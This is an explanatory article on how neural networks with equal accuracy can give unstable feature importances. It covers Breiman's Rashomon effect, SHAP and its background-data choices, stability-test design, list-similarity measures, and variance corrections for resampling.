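# When a neural network's predictions are stable but its weights and feature importances are not

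## Predictions, weights and feature importances

Two neural networks can predict the same outcome about equally well while relying on different inputs. Someone who has only one of them cannot tell from its accuracy that ranking the inputs by importance would give a different result for the other. This matters when people act on the ranking, as when a lender uses it to explain a refused loan or a biologist uses it to pick genes for the next experiment.

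In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained several models to predict whether a consignment of medical goods travelled by air or by surface (truck or ship), using 5,964 shipments with 47 input features. A network with one layer of eight units classified 84.4% of unseen shipments correctly on average, and a deeper one with three layers of 64 units classified 85.0%. In the smaller network, much of the importance fell on the destination country, with Nigeria and Zambia ranked highest, and on the type of product. In the deeper network, it fell on the quantity, price, weight and value of the goods. A planner would therefore study transport corridors or the cargo depending on which network's importances they used.

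Retraining a single design also changed which features ranked as most important. Balfaqih and Arief retrained their baseline network twenty times, each time on a different random split of the records, and compared the five most important features between every pair of runs. The average Jaccard similarity (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.38, or about two or three shared features out of five.

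### Networks, training and seeds

A network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Before training, the weights are small random values. Each training step uses a loss function to measure how far the network's outputs on a batch of examples are from the known answers, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The values reached after many steps are the fitted weights.

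Training a neural network involves several sources of randomness, three of which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) isolated in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. The computer generates these random choices from a number called a seed. Reusing a seed reproduces the run, at least on the same hardware and software, and changing it produces a different network. There is no reason to prefer one seed to another, so a conclusion that depends on the seed rests on an arbitrary choice.

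A network's fitted weights are a poor guide to which inputs are important. One network that Apicella and colleagues trained recognises spoken letters from 617 sound measurements. It has two layers of 256 units and about 230,000 weights, and only the weights in the first layer each apply to a single measurement. Different weights can also give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Explanation methods therefore mostly use the network's outputs, or how those outputs change with the input.

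### Four explanation methods

Write $f(x)$ for the network's output, say its score for one class, and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for the features of the input $x$.

The **input gradient** of feature $i$ is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at $x$, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes a little. It equals the feature's coefficient in a linear model but varies with $x$ in a network, where it can misrepresent how much the feature matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output.

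**Integrated gradients**, their remedy, adds up the slopes on the way from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The feature scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the flat example with baseline 0, the feature now gets a score of 1.

**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Reveal the features of an input one at a time in random order, and note how far the model's expected output moves when the value of feature $i$ arrives. The average move over all possible orders is the score:

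$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so software usually samples them. Balfaqih and Arief sampled 400 subsets per shipment. The sampling has its own seed, so SHAP scores can vary a little even when the network is fixed.

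Integrated gradients and SHAP both compare the input with a baseline, and the choice of baseline changes the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, worked through a minimal example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are valid, so two lists of feature importances are comparable only if the same method, with the same settings, produced both.

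**Permutation importance** compares a model's loss before and after one feature's values are shuffled among the records in a dataset. The model itself stays unchanged, and the method needs no slopes or baseline. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before it. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means its loss doubles without the feature's information.

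Permutation importance is a feature importance, which scores a feature over a whole dataset. The other three methods produce attributions, which score a feature for a single prediction. Analysts commonly turn attributions into an importance by averaging their absolute values over many inputs, but this loses information about individual predictions. In the random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that Balfaqih and Arief also trained, the Zambia indicator lowered the predicted probability of air transport by 0.27 on average for shipments bound for Zambia, and the Nigeria indicator raised it by 0.21 for shipments bound for Nigeria. Taking absolute values removes the direction of both effects, and the average also includes thousands of shipments that went to neither country. A feature can decide one person's case and still rank low in the importance list, so a stable list does not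 guarantee a stable explanation of any single decision.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

A feature's importance can describe how much a particular model uses it or how much information it carries about the outcome in the world the data came from. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed that a choice inside SHAP favours one meaning or the other. To compute $v(S)$, the software must fill in the features not yet revealed. If it draws their values at random, ignoring how features are correlated, only features that the model uses receive credit. If it draws values that fit the ones already revealed, credit also spreads to correlated features. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which was not in the model, scored zero under random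 filling but received credit under correlated filling.

Random filling did better at explaining how a model behaves, which is what a loan applicant wants to know. When Chen and colleagues moved hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average value in a model of loan default, the predicted risk fell much further if the ranking came from random filling. A biologist wants to learn about the disease rather than the model, and correlated filling did better at that. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model.

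If someone retrains the network and the list changes, both lists may be right if the question was about the model, because each describes a different network. The old list simply no longer applies once its network is replaced. Balfaqih and Arief found evidence for this reading in their six shipping models. When they replaced the five features that SHAP ranked highest with average values, the predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five randomly chosen features. The smallest shift in any model from replacing the top-ranked features was larger than the largest shift from replacing random ones. The lists differed between models, but each included features that its own model depended on.

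If the question was about the data, the two networks' importance lists are attempts to describe the same thing, so when they conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete. The spread between lists from different training runs acts as a margin of error, which a single run can't provide. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples from a dataset of 124 records and computed, for each resample, the range of a variable's importance over all well-performing models. The range ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, so some good models could do without the variable entirely, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so every good model needed it. Two researchers who each had one of those samples would have reached opposite conclusions about whether a good model needs the variable.

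In biology, such lists can become findings. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted logistic regressions, which are simpler than networks, to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue by gene activity. The models varied in how strongly they penalised large coefficients. Mean accuracy differed by 0.21 percentage points between the strongest and weakest penalties, but the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits with the strongest penalty and in none with the weakest. A reader who saw only one of the gene panels could not tell that the gene's inclusion depended on this setting.

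### Breiman's experiments and the Rashomon effect

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described this problem using two small experiments. The first used decision trees, models that sort cases by a sequence of questions about their features. After removing a random 2 to 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. In the second, he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input features, starting each run from new small random weights. The runs reached 32 distinct minima, which are settings of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. The test errors were about equal, but each minimum gave a different picture of the data. Breiman spent only a few sentences on these experiments and did not measure how much the trees or the pictures differed. Researchers still run both kinds of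 experiment at larger scale, changing the data slightly or changing the random seed.

His clearest illustration is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman wrote down three possible equations of this kind:

$$y = 2.1 + 3.8x_3 - 0.6x_8 + 83.2x_{12} - 2.1x_{17} + 3.2x_{27}$$

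$$y = -8.9 + 4.6x_5 + 0.01x_6 + 12.0x_{15} + 17.5x_{21} + 0.2x_{22}$$

$$y = -76.7 + 9.3x_2 + 22.0x_7 - 13.2x_8 + 3.4x_{11} + 7.2x_{28}$$

The three equations use fourteen variables in total. Only $x_8$ appears twice, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Anyone who fitted just one equation would form a definite but arbitrary view of which variables matter.

Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for data supporting several models almost equally, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. He did not present the effect as new, and quoted a 1989 textbook that had already warned that it was common. Researchers in applied statistics routinely read a fitted equation as a description of nature. Breiman concluded that they are learning about the model's mechanism, and that what they learn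 applies to nature only as far as the model imitates nature well.

Later researchers made the idea precise by defining the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. A computer can list the whole set for small decision trees, but for neural networks researchers have to sample it by training many networks, as Apicella and colleagues did with 100 per condition. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) reported that greater accuracy did not bring the agreement between models that one might have hoped for, drawing on a study of image classifiers, medical systems and language models. He and 39 colleagues trained copies of each system that usually differed only in their random starting weights. The copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test set but varied far more, sometimes ten times as much, on tests of other properties, such as accuracy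 on pixelated images. D'Amour realised only afterwards that Breiman had published a small version of the same experiment.

### Equal accuracy, equal labels and equal outputs

In most of these examples, "the models predict equally well" has meant that they give the same share of correct answers on test data. This is the weakest sense in which predictions can be stable, because two networks with equal accuracy may make their errors on different cases. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy in each pool averaged around 86%, with a standard deviation of half a point or less. On as many as half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels. Any given pair disagrees on fewer images, because at least one network is wrong wherever the two disagree. Two networks that each err on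 14% of images can therefore differ on at most 28%. Still, stable accuracy is weak evidence that the prediction for a single image is stable. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the share of images on which at least two near-best networks disagreed was typically below 20%.

A stricter standard is that two networks give the same label in every case. This is the standard that matters to someone whose loan application will be run again through a retrained model. The networks' output values can still differ. With a cutoff of 0.5, the loan is approved whether the predicted probability of repayment is 0.51 or 0.99.

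Two classifiers can predict the same label for every input and still have unrelated gradients except near the decision boundary. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved this for two-class classifiers in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. The construction starts with any classifier and any unrelated function that is continuous, bounded and differentiable almost everywhere. Adding a large enough constant to the function wherever the classifier predicts the first class makes it positive there, and subtracting one wherever the classifier predicts the second class makes it negative. The sign of the new function then matches every label. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change a gradient, so the gradients are still those of the unrelated function, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, and training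 might never produce them. But on German Credit, a standard credit-risk dataset, Black and colleagues found that networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

Equal output values are the strictest standard. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that if two networks give the same output for every possible input, their gradients and integrated gradients are identical, however much their weights differ. The same holds for SHAP and permutation importance when the settings and random draws are the same, because both use only the networks' outputs. A test set cannot establish that two networks agree on every possible input, because it compares them only at the inputs it contains. Input gradients depend on how the output changes immediately around a test input. Integrated gradients follows a line to a baseline that may resemble no real case,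 and SHAP and permutation importance combine values from different records. Two networks can differ at all these other points even when their predictions on the test data match exactly.

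## Setting up a stability test

In a stability test, the analyst computes feature importances many times under slightly changed conditions and compares how much they change to how much the predictions change across the same runs.

### Stating the claim and choosing what to vary

A stability test needs a claim that retraining could show to be false. "Income matters for default" is too vague. A testable version is "Income is among the three features with the highest permutation importance in networks trained this way on this bank's customers", because the analyst can check whether income is in the top three for each retrained network. The analyst should choose the explanation method, its settings and the length of the list before looking at any results. Two lists with different top threes may have the same top five, so an analyst who chooses the length afterwards could pick whichever looks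 better.

What to vary follows from the claim.

| What changes | What stays fixed | A claim that the test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training subset | Settings, test records | Another sample of patients would give the same top genes |
| One removed example | All other records, settings, seed | No single customer's record decides the list |
| Training seed | Data, settings | The list does not depend on an arbitrary number |
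| Input noise | The trained network | Two almost identical applicants get the same reasons |
| Seed of the explanation method | The trained network and the input | Running the software again gives the same reasons |

Passing one of these tests gives little assurance about the others. SHAP may return the same scores every time for one network and quite different scores for another. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) makes a similar distinction between explaining one fixed model and explaining a learning procedure, averaged over the models it could produce. Repeated shuffling or sampling on one trained network measures uncertainty only about that network.

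Changing the training subset also brings in some of the randomness of training, even with a fixed seed, because the same shuffle applied to different records gives a different training order. An analyst who wants to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed needs to train on each subset with several seeds.

### Repeating the work

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), Gan, Zikry and Allen used a design that others can copy for tabular data. They randomly split each dataset 100 times into 70% training and 30% test data. For each split, they fitted a model, recorded each feature's importance and predicted the test outcomes. They then compared the top k features between repeats, for every k from 1 to 30. They stopped any method that needed more than 12 hours for a single repeat, as Shapley values and permutation importance did on datasets with very many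 features.

Each split has its own test records, so Gan and colleagues could not directly compare test predictions between splits. Instead, they collected all the predictions each record received, about 30 per record over 100 splits. With enough data, it is simpler to set aside one test set before resampling and use it in every repeat. Any two runs then have predictions for the same records, and a difference between their importance lists cannot come from evaluating the runs on different people.

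The test should use records that the network has not trained on. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) cites a demonstration in which features made of pure noise looked important because their importance was calculated on the training data. Recording each run's accuracy also helps, because a network that trained badly may give a different list of important features for that reason alone. The analyst should report such runs separately rather than drop them without mention.

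There is no agreed number of repeats. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark of ways to estimate a model's error on new data, recommends about 25 repeats for one widely used method, whose intervals kept narrowing up to about 50. This recommendation is for error rates and may not carry over to importances, but 25 is a reasonable starting point when each repeat means training a network.

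### Why overlapping subsets understate the variation

Resampling makes feature importances look more stable than they are. If each repeat trains on 80% of the same dataset, any two training sets share at least three quarters of their records, so the repeats differ less than studies on fresh data would.

For a simple average, the size of the shortfall is known. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the individual records. Averages over fresh datasets of $n$ records have variance $S^2/n$. Averages over random subsets of $m$ records, drawn without replacement from one dataset of $n$, have variance

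$$\frac{S^2}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)=S^2\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

a standard result in survey sampling, which Kolenikov, in *Resampling inference with complex survey data*, writes in the form on the left. With $m = 0.8n$, the bracket on the right equals $1.25/n - 1/n = 0.25/n$. Repeated 80% subsets thus show only a quarter of the variance that fresh datasets would show. To undo this, one multiplies the observed variance by

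$$\frac{m}{n-m},$$

which is 4 in this case, so standard deviations double. The factor is 1 for subsets of half the data, 2.3 for 70% and 9 for 90%. When each repeat leaves out a single record, it is $n-1$, so tiny differences between such repeats are compatible with large differences between fresh datasets. Bertail and Politis, in *Extrapolation of Subsampling Distribution Estimators*, arrive at the same factor by treating a subset of size $m$ as if its size were $m/(1-m/n)$.

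The same result follows from correlation. Two random subsets share a fraction $m/n$ of their records on average, and the correlation between their averages is also $m/n$. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) gives the general rule that if estimates have pairwise correlation $r$, the variance observed among them is on average $1-r$ times the variance of a single estimate. For 80% subsets, $r = 0.8$, so the expected variance among the averages is a fifth of $S^2/(0.8n)$, or $0.25\,S^2/n$.

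Textbook advice on subsampling can mislead here because it assumes that the subset size $m$ is a tiny part of the total number of records $n$, so the overlap between subsets hardly matters. On this assumption, Geyer (2006), in *5601 Notes*, tells students to multiply the standard error from subsets by $\sqrt{m/n}$. With 80% subsets, this would shrink an already small variance further, to a fifth of the correct value. Geyer also describes the bootstrap, which draws $n$ records with replacement. For a simple average, it gives about the right variance without a correction, though copies of one record must not end up in both the training and the test data.

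A network's importance score is not a simple average, so the factor is only a guide. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (2024) makes the same adjustment for overlap in regression models with penalised coefficients, dividing the variance between subsets by one minus the share of data in each. A network's scores also vary with the random seed, and overlap hides only the variation due to the data. Suppose a feature's score has a variance of 5 across 80% subsets, and a variance of 3 when the network is retrained on one fixed subset with new seeds. Only the remaining 2 needs multiplying by 4, so the total is 3 + 8 = 11 rather than 20.

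The factor also applies only to variances of scores. It cannot convert the overlap between two top-10 lists into the overlap that fresh data would have given. An analyst who cares about the lists can train on subsets of half the data, for which the factor is 1, though the resulting networks may be somewhat worse.

A different correction applies when the analyst averages importances over many repeats and wants a margin of error for the average. The naive formula divides the variance between repeats by their number $K$, so the margin shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, even though nobody has collected any new data. For scores computed on held-out records, Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 to replace $1/K$ by

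$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

With 25 repeats of an 80/20 split, this is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and the interval becomes 2.7 times as wide. The added term, 0.25, is the reciprocal of $m/(n-m)$, but the two corrections are not interchangeable. Nadeau and Bengio's term concerns the error of an average of held-out scores, whereas $m/(n-m)$ rescales the spread of results that each depend directly on the overlapping subsets.

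The documentation of *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for feature importance, shows that intervals for permutation importance without Nadeau and Bengio's correction were far narrower than the actual spread of the scores across repeats. The correction rests on strong assumptions and does not fully solve the problem. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of model performance rather than importance, ordinary 95% intervals from cross-validation contained the true value only 55% of the time across 1,833 datasets. The correction raised this to about 76%.

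### Scoring the predictions

The simplest measure of prediction stability is label disagreement, the share of test cases to which two runs give different labels. With many runs, one can also calculate the entropy of the labels that each case received:

$$H=-\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of runs that predicted class $c$. If all runs agree, $H$ is 0. If nine runs in ten approve a loan and one refuses it, $H$ is 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and an even split gives the two-class maximum of 0.69. Entropy has the advantage of showing which applicants have unstable predictions, and these may be few.

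Both measures ignore changes that leave the label the same. The average squared difference between the two networks' outputs captures those too. If one network predicts a repayment probability of 0.51 and the other predicts 0.99, the squared difference is 0.23. This is the fairer comparison for testing whether the importances changed more than the function they describe.

### Scoring the lists

Suppose that two runs rank six features of loan applicants as follows.

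| Rank | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income | debt |
| 2 | debt | income |
| 3 | savings | age |
| 4 | age | savings |
| 5 | job tenure | job tenure |
| 6 | region | region |

Spearman correlation compares the positions of all the features. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are $p$ features without ties, it equals

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{p(p^2-1)}.$$

Four features moved by one place, so the correlation is $1 - 24/210 = 0.89$. The leading feature has changed and so has one of the top three, yet most people would take 0.89 to mean near-perfect agreement. The problem grows with the number of features. If both lists continued with forty more features in identical order, the correlation would exceed 0.999, even though the top features, the only ones people read, would differ as much as before.

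The top-$k$ Jaccard similarity compares only which features are in the top $k$. Here the two top-three lists share two of the four features that appear in either list, which gives 0.50. With $k = 3$ the similarity can take only four values (0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), and it is unaffected by the swap between income and debt.

Average overlap does reflect the order of the features. It is the mean share of common features across every depth from 1 to $k$. At depth 1 the lists have nothing in common, at depth 2 they share both features, and at depth 3 they share two out of three, so the average is $(0 + 1 + 0.67)/3 = 0.56$. A change in first place lowers every measure of this kind more than a change in third place, because it can affect the overlap at all later depths.

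Rank-biased overlap extends this idea to lists of any length. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, devised it for ranked lists such as the results of two search engines. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) writes it as

$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\,\theta^{d},$$

where $A_d$ is the share of common features at depth $d$. The persistence $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall off further down the list. For the two lists above, counting agreement as complete beyond the sixth place, the result is 0.76 with a persistence of 0.8 and 0.46 with a persistence of 0.5. A rank-biased overlap without its persistence is therefore impossible to interpret.

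The same pair of lists has scored anywhere from 0.46 to 0.89, depending on the similarity measure. For someone who will act on the top three features, Jaccard similarity matches the decision most closely, but average overlap is better if the order also matters. Both measures need a stated rule for ties. Some explanation methods give most features a score of exactly zero, and software that orders tied features by column number will then create agreement unrelated to the model.

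### Comparing the two kinds of score

Subtracting one score from the other doesn't give a meaningful gap between predictions and importances, because the scores have different scales. Gan and colleagues turn each record's entropy into a stability score by taking $e^{-H}$, so that full agreement gives 1. With two classes, the worst possible score is $e^{-0.69} = 0.5$, while a Jaccard similarity can fall to 0. A prediction score of 0.5 means that the labels were split evenly between the two classes, whereas a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 between two top-3 lists means that only one feature changed. For numerical outcomes, they replace $H$ with the standard deviation, so the score depends on the units unless the analyst standardises the outcome first.

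Predictions and feature lists also differ in how much they agree by chance. In a credit dataset where 6.7% of customers default, two classifiers that each flagged a random 6.7% of customers would agree on 87% of all customers. Two random lists of $k$ features out of $p$ would share, on average, a fraction $k/p$ of their features. A good test therefore compares each score with the level expected by chance for that type of score.

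The chance overlap $k/p$ is the easiest baseline. For five features out of 47, as in Balfaqih and Arief's shipping networks, it is 0.11, or about half a feature in common. They found two or three common features between retrained networks, which is well above chance but unimpressive for a planner. Random lists of three features out of eight already have more than one in common on average, so the same overlap would mean much less there. Overlap above chance shows only that the lists are not pure noise.

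For attributions, it is more informative to compare different inputs to the same model. Suppose an applicant's top-3 lists from two networks overlap by 60%. If two randomly chosen applicants' lists from a single network also overlap by 60%, the agreement between networks may come from features that rank highly for every applicant. In that case, the lists would contain little stable information about this applicant.

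Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use randomized rankings instead. They start from one ordering and disturb it at random, so that a ranking in which $t$ pairs of features have switched order has a probability proportional to $q^t$. In the loan example, $t = 2$, because income switched with debt and savings with age. A small $q$ keeps the rankings close to the original. They vary $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, a range chosen to match the variation seen in practice, and calculate how much two such rankings differ on average. This is a stricter standard than chance because the random rankings are all variations on the same ordering, but the result depends on the choice of $q$.

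### Variation from the network and from SHAP itself

When an explanation changes after a complete rerun, the cause may be a different network or different random draws inside the explanation method. These causes need different remedies, since retraining more carefully will not help if the noise comes from SHAP. Hwang and colleagues separated them by using two random seeds. One controlled model training, and the other controlled which records SHAP used to fill in the features not yet revealed. They first varied the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then varied the explanation seed with the trained model fixed.

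The stability test used four datasets: Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features) and ACS Income (45,960 people in a US survey, 8 features). The models trained on each were a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, an ordinary neural network and an FT-Transformer, which adapts the network design behind language models to tables. SHAP ran five times per test case, each time with 100 background records and up to 1,024 feature subsets. The five runs give ten pairs per test case, which are not independent because each run appears in four of them. Even with these modest settings, one run on the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about a day on a data-centre graphics processor.

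On the two small datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On the two large ones, rerunning SHAP usually changed them more. A likely reason is that more training data constrain the model more tightly, while the background sample stays at 100 records. Hwang and colleagues could not fully isolate the effect of the background sample, because their software did not let them control the random choice of feature subsets. This matters mainly for German Credit, where 16 features have 65,536 subsets. With ten features or fewer, the budget covers every subset.

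With the model fixed, the results for SHAP's own randomness depended heavily on the measure. The straight-line distance between two sets of attributions exceeded its random baseline in about 0% of comparisons. For the FT-Transformer, the measure based on top-3 lists exceeded its baseline in 24% of comparisons on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

Part of this contrast comes from the baselines. For the distance, Hwang and colleagues imagined a total importance of 0.4 divided at random among the features, with 60% to 80% of it going on average to roughly the top third of them. If feature $i$ receives a share $s_i$ on average, the expected squared distance between two such divisions is

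$$2\,(0.4)^2\cdot\frac{1-\sum_i s_i^2}{1+\kappa},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ makes the divisions more alike. For ten features, the lowest value in their parameter range gives a threshold of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds typically lay within 0.01 of the explanation that used all the training data, so they had no realistic chance of crossing it. The threshold for top-3 lists, by contrast, lies below the smallest change that is possible. "Exceeding the baseline" there just means that at least one of the three features changed.

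The ranking of features can change between runs even when the attributions barely move, so anyone who reads the explanation as a ranked list needs a measure based on ranks. In the loan example, suppose the first four features have attributions of 0.10, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.04 in the first run, and 0.09, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.05 in the second. The Euclidean distance between the runs is only 0.02, but the first and second features have swapped ranks, and so have the third and fourth.

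Features above third place also changed between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature of the FT-Transformer's explanation differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs, and for about two thirds of borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons. Longer lists changed more often. On German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing the background, the top two features changed in 14% of comparisons and the top five in 46%. Lists were even less stable when the dataset had very many features. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top three differed in about four out of five comparisons.

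Confident predictions sometimes had unstable explanations. Predictions between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had less stable explanations than those above 0.9 or below 0.1, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the pattern reversed for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions in such cases are so small and close together that slight noise reorders them. One German Credit applicant had a 0.94 predicted probability of being a bad risk, yet two runs of SHAP on the same network produced top-3 lists with no feature in common. Over five runs, credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This was an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same data, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

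The format of the report on this applicant is useful for anyone who must present an explanation. It gives each feature's median attribution, the range of its attributions and ranks, and how many of the five runs placed it in the top three. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs, which a single list would not have shown.

### Choosing the background data

The background records cause much of SHAP's randomness, so choosing them more carefully may reduce it. Hwang and colleagues tried a method that selects 100 records to resemble the whole training set as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature still changed 32.0% of the time, down from 42.9%. They also tried K-Means, which groups the records into 100 clusters and uses their centres as the background records. SHAP then gave almost the same explanation every time.

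The K-Means explanations were repeatable but often far from those that used the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of them, depending on the model, had a different top three features from the full-data reference. For the decision tree, 89% did, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. The comparison is most reliable for trees, because some of the neural networks' outputs differed slightly between the sampled runs and the reference runs. Cluster centres describe a different population from the original records, so the scores measure something slightly different. An analyst who only checked whether SHAP gave the same result twice would have preferred K-Means, even though the random backgrounds were closer to the reference.

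Using more background records makes SHAP slower, but its top three features change less often. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons with a changed top three fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to zero once SHAP used all 313 training records. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks still showed a change with the full background, presumably because SHAP was still sampling feature subsets.

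Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested the same setting for importances over a whole dataset. They trained a network with two hidden layers to predict deaths among intensive-care admissions, then drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and compared the resulting rankings of vital signs and laboratory values. Going from 100 to 1,000 background records cut the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. When they divided each ranking into quarters, the average Jaccard similarity between matching quarters was 0.87 with 100 records and 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score for the exact order rose from 0.43 to only 0.64. The top and bottom quarters were the most stable, and variables in the middle changed places most. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 records, which looks like enough to show roughly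 which variables matter to this network but too few to establish their exact order. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background records, so Yuan and colleagues advise a trial with 100 to find out how many are practical.

Repeating the runs cannot reveal a bias that they all share. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) points out that when one outcome is rare, a background with the same mix of outcomes as the data consists mostly of the common outcome. The baseline prediction is then low, and cases with the rare outcome probably receive inflated SHAP values. Every rerun with such a background will have the same tendency, so the analyst has to choose the background on its merits and report it with the SHAP values.

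Even for a fixed model, permutation importance varies with the random shuffles and the choice of records used to measure the loss. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that the choice of records contributes more variance than the number of shuffles. Repeating the shuffle many times on a small test set therefore gives a precise estimate only for those records, and using a larger test set does more to stabilise the ranking.

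## Reading importance from the fitted weights

The importances discussed so far come from a network's outputs. An older approach is to read them from the fitted weights, which takes almost no computing and needs no background records or sampling. This makes sense in a linear regression with standardised features, where each feature has one coefficient and a larger coefficient means a larger effect on the prediction. In a network, however, a feature acts through many hidden units (the units between the inputs and the output), and very different weights can produce exactly the same predictions.

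### Different weights, identical predictions

Take a small loan network with two inputs, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, and two hidden ReLU units, A and B:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2)$$

For an applicant with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, unit A produces 1.5 and unit B produces 3, so the output is $3 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 3 = 7.5$.

Listing unit B before unit A doesn't change the sum, but it moves every weight to a different position. A layer of 10 units has $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orderings, and a layer of 256 units, like those in the spoken-letter network of Apicella and colleagues, has more than $10^{506}$. The ordering a training run ends up with depends on the random starting weights. The third unit in one network therefore has no particular relation to the third unit in another, so comparing their weights position by position is meaningless.

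ReLU units also allow weights to be rescaled without changing the network's output. Suppose we multiply unit A's incoming weights by 10, from 2 and −1 to 20 and −10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10, from 3 to 0.3. For the same applicant, the unit now produces 15 instead of 1.5, and $0.3 \times 15$ is still 4.5. This works for every input and every positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. (If the unit has a constant term, that must be multiplied too.) Each hidden unit can be rescaled by a different factor, so no weight in the network has a meaningful size on its own. Many training recipes penalise the sum of squared weights, which removes this freedom by favouring one scale for each unit, but the units can still be reordered without changing the penalty.

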